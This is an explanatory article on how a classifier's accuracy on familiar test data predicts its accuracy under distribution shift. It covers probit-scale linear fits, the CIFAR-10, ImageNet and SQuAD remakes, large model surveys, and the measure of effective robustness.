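# Accuracy on the line: how well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

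## What it means to predict accuracy on new data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Developers usually estimate accuracy by training the classifier on part of their data and testing it on the rest. A score of 95% on this test set is good evidence of how accurate the classifier will be on more data from the same source. But users often have data from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a different camera, and they can't predict the classifier's accuracy on that data from the 95% alone.

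Researchers who tested many models on both familiar and new data found that the two accuracies, on a suitable scale, often fall close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, after surveying a wide range of models and datasets. The pattern fails on some datasets, but where it holds, a model's accuracy on familiar data is enough to predict its accuracy on new data.

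### Familiar and new data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data for the same task from a different source, and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, reports accuracy drops under two such shifts. A chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou had an ID accuracy of 97.9% and an OOD accuracy of 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still identified 99.4% of the pneumonia cases there, but only 59.4% of the healthy patients. For a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna, accuracy fell from 81.7% ID to 65.2% on images from Barcelona.

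A shift is natural if it arises in data as people collect them. For example, wildlife cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, and a model trained on photographs from some cameras must then work on others. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with natural shifts, including one of wildlife camera photographs, one of tissue slides from different hospitals, and one of satellite images, with training data from before 2013 and test data from 2016 onwards. A shift is synthetic if someone creates it by altering existing examples, such as by adding artificial fog to a test photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones.

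Most of the models in this research had standard training, also called empirical risk minimization, which adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the training examples. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter. Standard training on current users' email reduces the filter's mistakes on their email, but it uses no information about a new user, who receives a different mix of messages.

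Standard training will also exploit any feature that lowers the average error, including a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training source but not, or in the opposite direction, in the new source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one in chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network could identify the hospital from the image alone in more than 99.9% of cases, so a model could use the hospital to help predict pneumonia. A model trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.) To test the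 explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which one hospital had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other. Results improved on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

### One point per model

To make the basic plot, researchers train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the settings and the amount of data. They score every model on an in-distribution (ID) test set and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. They draw one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that does equally well on both test sets lies on the diagonal, and a model that does worse on the new data lies below it.

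Straight lines on raw percentages fit some of these plots well, but they cannot hold over the whole range of accuracies. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues remade the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For models that scored between 83% and 98% on the original test set, they found that new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points. That formula gives zero at an original accuracy of 43%, and an impossible accuracy of about minus 56% for a model that guesses at random, which would score 10% on either test set.

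The probit transform removes this difficulty by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The transform, Φ⁻¹, runs the other way, from a share to the corresponding z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64, and the values grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% covers about the same distance on this scale as going from 50% to 85%. That is a reasonable way to count progress, because the first of these improvements removes nine errors in ten. A line on the new scale never predicts an impossible accuracy:

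Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

Recht and colleagues found that this form fitted their data better than raw percentages did, and Miller and colleagues report the same for a much larger set of models. Taori and colleagues used the logit, a similar stretching function. The choice of scale is empirical, based on how well it straightens the points.

The slope is how much predicted OOD accuracy rises, in probit units, for each extra probit unit of ID accuracy. The intercept is the predicted OOD accuracy, in probit units, of a model with 50% ID accuracy, because 50% becomes 0 on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy across models that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line does no better than predicting the average for every model. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports,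 among other fits, an R² of 0.999 for one remake of CIFAR-10, 0.738 for the wildlife cameras and 0.263 for the hospital tissue slides. A high R² is easier to reach when the models range from poor to excellent, because the scatter around the line is then small compared with the differences in accuracy between models. It does not mean that the line can predict which of two models will do better OOD when their ID accuracies differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

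### A worked example

CIFAR-10.2 is the remake with the R² of 0.999. Lu, Nott and colleagues released it in *CIFAR 10.2* with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Baek and colleagues give a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287 for models trained on the original CIFAR-10. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the probit is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.768 gives 1.263, and subtracting 0.287 leaves 0.976. The predicted OOD accuracy is the share of the bell curve below 0.976, which is 83.6%.

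| ID accuracy | In probit units | Predicted OOD, in probit units | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.359 | 64.0% | 16.0 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.697 | 75.7% | 14.3 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.976 | 83.6% | 11.4 |
| 98% | 2.054 | 1.290 | 90.2% | 7.8 |

As accuracy on familiar data rises from 80% to 95%, accuracy on new data rises by about 19.5 points. The gain is larger on new data even though the slope is below 1, because the slope applies to probit units, and a probit unit covers more percentage points in the middle of the scale, where the OOD accuracies lie, than near the top. The line meets the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, at about 11%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories.

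Measured scores will not match such predictions exactly, partly because a score on a test set of 2,000 images is itself uncertain. Recht and colleagues' remake of CIFAR-10 was that size, and for a model that scored 85.2% on it, they give a 95% confidence interval from 83.5% to 86.7%.

### Lower scores, stable rankings and a formula

People who describe these plots often conflate three claims, each supported by different evidence: that OOD accuracy is lower than ID accuracy, that models keep the same ranking on both, and that OOD accuracy can be computed from ID accuracy.

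Accuracy often falls on new data, but not always. Recht and colleagues also made three new test sets for ImageNet, a much larger photograph benchmark, using correctly labeled images from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in how often paid annotators had picked each image as an example of its category. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original in this respect, but rose by 2.1 points on the set with the most frequently picked images. All ten WILDS datasets show a drop, but Koh and colleagues chose them for that reason. They also list other real shifts, including some in driving scenes and product reviews, that caused no appreciable drop.

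Accuracy can also drop because the new data is harder rather than unfamiliar. Wheat heads are harder to count where the crop grows densely, so a model would do worse on denser fields even if it had trained on fields like them. Where they could, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on a mixture of old and new data and testing both models on the same new data. On the satellite images, the second model scored 48.6% in its worst region and the original scored 32.3%, so harder images cannot explain that gap.

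A stable ranking is enough for choosing a model. On the remade CIFAR-10 test set, the models that had ranked 1st, 27th, 30th and 31st kept their ranks, and the one that had ranked 16th moved up to 14th. But a stable ranking doesn't determine how much accuracy each model loses. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

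A model's OOD accuracy can be computed from its ID accuracy only if models with equal ID accuracy also have nearly equal OOD accuracy. This can hold without any drop in accuracy. On the ImageNet set where scores rose, the points still lay close to a line. The hospital tissue slides show that it can fail where the drop is large. Standard models for those slides averaged 93.2% ID and 70.3% OOD in the WILDS tests, but when Miller and colleagues trained many different models on them, the ones with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Random guessing would score 50%, since the task is to say whether or not a patch contains tumour. A user who knew only that a model had 95% ID accuracy, as in the opening question, could therefore predict almost nothing about its accuracy at that hospital.

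Fitting the line requires correct labels for the new data, as Baek and colleagues point out, and these are often expensive. Once researchers have scored enough models on labelled new data, they can predict the next model's result from its ID score alone. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats prediction without any OOD labels as a separate problem, and one approach to it uses the agreement between models' answers.

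By 2025, some researchers were removing the effect of ID accuracy before looking for other patterns in OOD accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, found that larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for ID accuracy. It used a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after subtracting what a third predicts. In one family of models, the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, so extra parameters did not explain the better scores. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models before testing whether success on one OOD test set goes with success on another.

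### Why theory did not suggest a line

Learning theorists had worked on the relation between the two accuracies for years before anyone drew these plots. Their results are upper limits on error. The simplest one in Ben-David and colleagues reads:

OOD error ≤ ID error + distance between the two input distributions + difference between the two labelling rules

The distance here is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Finite samples cannot give a reliable estimate of it, and it counts differences that would not affect any realistic model. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replaced it with a distance that counts only sets of inputs on which two models of the chosen type could disagree. Distances of this kind can be estimated from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the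 classifier does, the larger the distance. The last term becomes the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two sources. If no model does well on both, a model trained only on the first source is unlikely to do well on the second. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that the classical results all combine source error, a distance and a joint-error term.

Such limits can be very loose. In the pneumonia study, a network could distinguish NIH from Mount Sinai radiographs almost perfectly, so the distance is near its maximum and the limit on error is about 100% or higher. But the AUC of a model trained on NIH images fell only from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images.

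Even a tighter limit on the gap between ID and OOD accuracy would not imply a linear relationship between them. Miller and colleagues summarize the classical results as an upper limit, d, on this gap. If d is 20 percentage points, a model with 95% ID accuracy may score anywhere from 75% to 100% on the new data, and a model with 80% may score anywhere from 60% to 100%. The CIFAR-10.2 predictions of 83.6% and 64.0% fall within these ranges, but so do 76% and 90%, which would reverse the ranking. Models whose accuracies show no linear trend could also satisfy the limit. The limit determines OOD accuracy precisely only when d is close to zero, which requires the two accuracies to be nearly equal. On CIFAR-10.2, OOD accuracy is predictable from ID accuracy even though the two differ by more than 11 points when ID accuracy is 95%.

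The limit and the line are compatible because the limit comes from a theorem about all classifiers of a given type, while the line describes only the models that people actually train. The theorem therefore has to allow for classifiers that are off the line. Miller and colleagues describe an easy way to make one, by replacing some of a trained model's answers with random guesses. If half the answers of the 95% model in the worked example became guesses, its ID accuracy would fall to 52.5% and its OOD accuracy to about 46.8%, roughly six points above what the line gives for an ID accuracy of 52.5%.

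## Surveys of trained models that found a line

The researchers who first plotted the line were checking for overfitting. For almost ten years, developers had compared image classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, keeping the designs that scored well and dropping the rest. This can favour models that happen to suit those images, which is called adaptive overfitting. If this had happened on a large scale, part of the published progress would not carry over to new photographs.

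### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new test images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* and tried to keep them as close to the originals as possible. CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures grouped by search keyword. The team traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and drew new images in the same proportions. Matching the proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane category is "stealth bomber", so a new set made up mostly of airliners would have differed from the original. One author selected candidates under the original labelling instructions, a second reviewed them, and nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete.

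They then scored 30 models on both test sets. Most of the neural networks lost between 4 and 10 points. VGG and ResNet, two widely used designs, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and re-tuning the settings recovered only about 0.6 points. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet as well. In that study, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain losses of that size, since a test on 10,000 new images measures accuracy to within about one point.

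A single model's accuracy could drop on the new images because of overfitting to the old test set or because of a distribution shift between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing models from different years. Later developers had seen more test results, so overfitting should have caused the largest drops in the newest models, with scores on the new images leveling off while scores on the old ones kept rising. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and the better models lost fewer points. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old images went with an average of 1.69 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19).

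The stable ranking is better evidence about overfitting than the slope, because the slope depends on whether one compares errors in percentage points or as a ratio. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, and an older method's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%. The better model's error rate rose by fewer points but nearly tripled, while the older method's less than doubled. The ranking is the same under either measure, and heavy overfitting should have changed it. However, Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave both the ranking and the line intact.

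### A bias in the ImageNet remake

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the step that matched new images to old ones. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on the share of annotators who accepted each image, which is a noisy measurement with as few as ten votes per image. The original images had already passed a quality filter, while the candidates came from Flickr searches and included many poor examples. A high share of votes was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an original image.

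Engstrom and colleagues give an analogy with coins. If you toss a pile of fair coins ten times each and keep the ones that land heads every time, their record matches that of coins rigged to always land heads. Another ten tosses would distinguish the fair coins from the rigged ones.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes by showing old and new images together in the same grids, with 40 annotators per image. Annotators accepted the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. In the first round of votes, the new images had the slightly higher rate, 73% against 71%. After reweighting the new images to match the originals' true acceptance rates, the researchers estimated the average drop in accuracy at 3.6 points (±1.5) instead of 11.7 (±1.0). The 3.6 comes from a fitted statistical model, and a simpler correction gave 4.6. The bias also appeared when they rebuilt the test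 set from the original votes, using five per image instead of ten. This made the matching noisier, and the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

After the correction, adjusted accuracies were still a linear function of the original ones, but the slope fell from 1.13 (±0.05) to 1.01 (±0.09). ImageNet therefore no longer provides good evidence that better models lose fewer points. This weakens the case against overfitting but doesn't overturn it, because a slope of about 1 still means that gains on the old images carried over almost in full. The remaining 3.6-point drop could reflect overfitting, a distribution shift or further bias in the votes. The cause matters little for prediction, because a set of slightly harder images is still a new source of data, and a model's accuracy on the old images still predicts its accuracy on that set.

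### The same test on question answering

Both remakes consisted of photographs, and most of the models were convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the test on text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the marked words overlap with a reference answer.

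The team built four new test sets with nearly the same procedure and crowdworker instructions as the original SQuAD, changing only the source of the passages. They scored more than 100 models submitted to the public SQuAD leaderboard. The lines below are fits to raw F1 scores.

| Source of new passages | Average drop in F1 | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
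| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The models scored almost as well on new Wikipedia passages as before, so years of competition had produced little or no overfitting. The plots could have revealed overfitting if it had occurred. Developers had trained three models on SQuAD's public development set, and these models stood apart from the trend when Miller and colleagues compared scores on that set with scores on the hidden test set.

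Scores fell several times more on Reddit and Amazon than on the New York Times, but the drops were still predictable. The line accounted for about nine tenths of the variation, and for Amazon the probit transform raised R² from 0.89 to 0.94. However, the line would have badly overestimated the New York Times score of XLNet, the top model on SQuAD. XLNet lost nearly 10 points there, while BERT lost about 2. A variant of XLNet with almost the same SQuAD score did not have such a large drop.

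Humans were also far from the line. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each test set, and their scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The new passages were therefore not much harder for a careful reader. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required also explained little of the models' drops in score. The line describes the models that people had built for SQuAD, and it need not hold for other kinds of readers, such as humans.

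### More than 3,000 models

These studies left open whether the line appeared only on remade benchmarks. Miller and colleagues designed their 2021 survey to find out. For each pair of datasets, they plotted one point per model on probit axes. They trained the models independently, with different architectures, optimization methods and random seeds.

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, using several test sets per model and also scoring many models at intermediate points in training.

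The new data came from four kinds of source. The first was remade test sets, which included CIFAR-10.1 by Recht and colleagues, the later CIFAR-10.2 from the worked example, and ImageNetV2, a remake of ImageNet. The second was separate benchmarks, CINIC-10 and STL-10, which share all or most of CIFAR-10's categories but take their photographs from ImageNet. The third was altered versions of existing images and artificially rendered ones. The fourth was field data from WILDS, including satellite images (FMoW) and wildlife photographs (iWildCam).

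| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | Same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
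| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras not in the training data | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras not in the training data | 63 | 0.536 |

The household-objects row extends the finding beyond classification, to estimating an object's position and orientation from one image. An estimate counts as correct if its average error is below 10% of the object's diameter. In the satellite row, the OOD score is accuracy in whichever world region the model handles worst, usually Africa, so the line held when date and geography changed together.

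Miller and colleagues list all of these as precise linear trends, but that overstates the fit for the wildlife models trained from scratch, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.536). Some of the scatter is measurement error. The wildlife score is macro F1, which averages a separate score for each species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, so each model's score is very uncertain. When the researchers held one training setting (weight decay) fixed, every model except one was within its margin of error of the line. Even so, predictions of a wildlife model's score on new cameras are much less precise than predictions of a CIFAR-10 model's score on a remake.

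The survey also found shifts with weak trends or none, including the hospital tissue slides and images with some kinds of artificial noise. Miller and colleagues therefore state their claim as a conjecture about particular shifts. For CIFAR-10.1, for example, they propose that any model with standard training on CIFAR-10 has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the value the line gives, which a single well-measured model could refute.

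### Which changes move a model along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time to see whether any of them shifted a model off the line, which training more models of the same kind would not show. For CIFAR-10, they used ridge regression (a simple linear method), a random-features model and ResNets, which had low, middling and high accuracy respectively.

They first changed the settings. The ResNets had 18 to 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, including some very poor choices. Next they followed ResNets through training, measuring accuracy after each of 350 passes through the data. Finally they cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. Accuracy varied widely in all three experiments, but the points stayed on the line already fitted to the full collection, with an R² of 0.99. A half-trained network had about the same OOD accuracy as a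 weaker, fully trained model with the same ID accuracy.

The same held on CINIC-10, foggy images and satellite images. On the satellite images, R² was above 0.99 when the OOD score was average accuracy and above 0.91 when it was worst-region accuracy. The main exception was models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs, for which changing the weight decay changed the relation between ID and OOD scores.

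On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training images), kernel machines, random forests and logistic regression, all working directly on pixels. These older methods have little in common with deep networks beyond the training data, but their OOD accuracy was about what the networks' trend would predict from their ID accuracy.

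The ImageNet version of this test was stricter because the researchers fitted the line only to standard neural networks, then checked how close the older methods fell to it. The older methods were close to the line on ImageNetV2 and on collections of sketches and artistic renditions. On three other test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied poses and scenes, the line predicted these low-accuracy models less well. Extending a line far below the accuracies used to fit it is therefore riskier than the CIFAR-10 results alone suggest.

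### Medical scans and later surveys

An MRI scan is faster if the scanner makes fewer measurements, but software must then reconstruct the image from incomplete data. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four reconstruction methods, each in several variants. Two were trained neural networks, one was a network that starts from random values for every scan and uses no training data, and one was a classical method that uses no network. The score measured how closely the reconstruction matched a reference image from a full scan.

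Darestani and colleagues tested three shifts: knee scans from a different collection, brain scans after tuning on knees (and the reverse), and a set of especially difficult scans. To choose the difficult scans fairly, they took the 100 out of 995 on which a fifth method did worst. Every method lost a similar amount under each shift, and scores on the new scans rose linearly with scores on the old ones. The two untrained methods use the original data only to tune a few settings, so patterns learned from a training set cannot explain their losses. The researchers conclude that the difficult scans, at least, are themselves harder to reconstruct.

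Four methods is a small number for fitting a line, though. VarNet, the best network, was particularly sensitive to the resolution of the second knee collection, so the researchers corrected the resolution by hand to make the comparison fair. The plotted trend therefore leaves out a failure that a hospital could run into.

Surveys from 2025 repeat the image experiments with newer models, with mixed results. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) tested models that learn from unlabeled images before a final step that uses labels. Their ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, on artistic renditions and on a set of images chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. At 0.6, a line would account for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.36). *CNS-Bench* also found ID and OOD accuracy correlated,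 on images altered in graded steps. The ImageNetV2 result has therefore held up well with newer training methods, but ID accuracy can be a much weaker guide when the type of image changes more.

### What a collection of models leaves open

The models in these surveys were a convenience sample. Researchers used architectures with public code, leaderboard submissions and whatever variations they had the resources to train. About 60% of the models in the 2021 survey were trained on CIFAR-10, and many differed only in their settings. A narrow confidence interval for the slope is informative about similar models, but a new kind of model may not follow the same line. Miller and colleagues call their experiments evidence for the conjecture and "not ultimate proof". The shifts they tested were also a convenience sample. One of the three field datasets they took from WILDS, the tissue slides, showed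 no line.

The models also resemble one another. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. If two models misclassify mostly the same images, testing the second adds little information. This similarity might even explain why overfitting was so hard to find, since developers choosing among near-identical models have little chance of picking one that suits the test set by accident.

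A survey of many models does not necessarily cover many kinds of model. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compared ID and OOD accuracy across 3,000 architectures, but all of them were vision transformers. It also used rank correlation, which measures agreement in order and cannot show whether the points form a line. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of 326 image classifiers, found that correlations between measures of model quality can differ between subgroups. For example, among convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet, those that better resisted deliberately misleading changes to an image did worse on OOD data, but this pattern was absent among networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A trend across a mixed collection may therefore not hold within a particular family of models.

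A correlation across models does not prove that raising one model's ID accuracy will raise its OOD accuracy. A better architecture or more training data could improve both without either affecting the other. The experiments on training time and training-set size come closer to a causal test because the researchers changed one thing and measured both accuracies, but they establish the effect only for those changes. For example, a model in the pneumonia study could have gained ID accuracy by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, which would not have helped it on the X-rays from Indiana.

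In the first CIFAR-10 study, Cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random patch of each image, raised accuracy on the new images by more than the line predicted. Adding it to one strong network raised accuracy on the original test set by 0.12 points, or 12 images out of 10,000. The slope of 1.62 that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2018 implies a gain of about 0.2 points on the new images, but the actual gain was about 1.5. That was only about 30 images out of 2,000, so luck may have contributed. A second network gained about 1 point on the original images and 2.2 on the new ones, where the line predicted 1.6.

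## Effective robustness: measuring a gain beyond the line

Cutout raised accuracy on the original images as well as the new ones, so only part of its gain on the new images is evidence of robustness. Where the line holds, anything that raises ID accuracy should raise OOD accuracy too. In 2020, Taori and colleagues observed that researchers typically called a method robust because it raised accuracy on a shifted test set. In many cases, the models had simply become more accurate on ordinary images.

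Taori and colleagues address this problem by comparing each model's OOD accuracy with the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for it. Comparing the drop from ID to OOD accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because the drop shrinks as accuracy rises along the CIFAR-10.2 line. A better model with standard training would therefore seem more robust than a worse one.

### Effective and relative robustness

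The comparison requires a baseline function, β. To build it, Taori and colleagues took only models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special robustness method. They converted the ID and OOD accuracies to the logit scale, where an accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1−p)), and fitted a straight line. For an ID accuracy x, β(x) is the OOD accuracy on that line, converted back to a percentage. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below this prediction:

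ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some new method, with the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

A useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. For example, on the CIFAR-10.2 line, using the probit scale instead of the logit, a model with 95% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 83.6%. If its actual OOD accuracy is 87%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A baseline model would need about 96.7% ID accuracy to do as well on the new images. The model's relative robustness depends on which model the developer started with.

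| Change | ID and OOD accuracy before | ID and OOD accuracy after | Effective robustness after | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method that helps only on new data | 95%, 83.6% | 95%, 87.0% | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Ordinary improvement along the line | 90%, 75.7% | 95%, 83.6% | 0 | +7.9 |
| Method that costs too much accuracy | 98%, 90.2% | 95%, 87.0% | +3.4 | −3.2 |
| Random guesses for half the answers | 95%, 83.6% | 52.5%, 46.8% | +6.2 | −36.8 |

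The second row has relative but not effective robustness. Mania and Sra (2020) describe this case in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, where a new model beats its predecessors but stays on their line. Such a model is still worth having, but it is not evidence of a remedy for the distribution shift. The last row, the opposite case, has the highest effective robustness in the table even though the change ruined the model. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also notes that an effectively robust model can have low OOD accuracy compared with other models.

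Effective robustness is also uncertain because it includes the sampling error of the OOD score. With 2,000 test images, the 3.4 points could be anywhere from about 2 to 5, even if the line were exact.

### A census of ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, most of which were synthetic changes such as blur and noise at several strengths. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data.

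The seven natural shifts included four new sets of images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and still frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more used the same videos to test consistency, giving a model credit for a frame only if it also correctly classified every similar neighbouring frame, up to 20 in all. The seventh was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The baseline line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (R² = 1.00) and the YTBB-Robust frames less closely (0.83).

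On ImageNetV2, most methods made almost no difference:

| Model | Method or extra data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Cutout | 77.1% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix (mixes several altered copies of an image) | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment (distorts images with a second network) | 76.7% | +0.7 |
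| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 62.4% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 categories | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | +1.1 |

Standard models fall within about a point of the line. A wide ResNet-101 scored −0.9 and GoogLeNet +1.0, and different copies of ResNet-50 with standard training ranged from −0.8 to +0.3. The results for Cutout, AugMix, DeepAugment and adversarial training are all within this variation, so Cutout's apparent gain on the CIFAR-10 remake did not recur on the ImageNet remake.

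Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, produced more effective robustness on the video consistency tests. It averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust across all the adversarially trained models. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames also differ only slightly. But these models had lost so much accuracy that ordinary models still did better on the shifted frames. Among versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarial training produced an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5.

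Some kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered images to the training set, helped on only one shift. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3 points on the YTBB-Robust frames, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.2 points.

The methods were more successful on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions that Taori and colleagues later added to the study. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7. The summary that robustness methods offer "little to no improvement" on natural shifts therefore describes photographs more accurately than art.

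### More data and more diverse data

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The ResNet-101 in the table trained on about 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet model and showed no gain in effective robustness. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Gains on ImageNet-R reached 29.1 points, but the extra training images may have included paintings and sculptures, which would make such renditions more familiar to these models than to the others.

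Taori and colleagues tested whether the amount of data was responsible by training models on smaller parts of ImageNet. They cut the number of images per category by factors of up to 32 and, in a separate experiment, reduced the number of categories to as few as 125. These cuts changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness. More data from the same source moves a model along the line, as Miller and colleagues also found, so any gain beyond it probably depends on what the additional images contain. These experiments can't rule out an effect that appears only in datasets larger than ImageNet. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, soon showed a much larger gain.

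Later studies also found few methods that improved both effective and relative robustness. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) tested robustness methods on models with few training examples and found that the methods often failed to improve both.

### Synthetic tests as a substitute

Natural test sets are expensive to collect, so it would be convenient to use artificial changes instead. Taori and colleagues computed each model's effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts and correlated the two, leaving out the standard models. Robustness to image corruptions such as blur and noise had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

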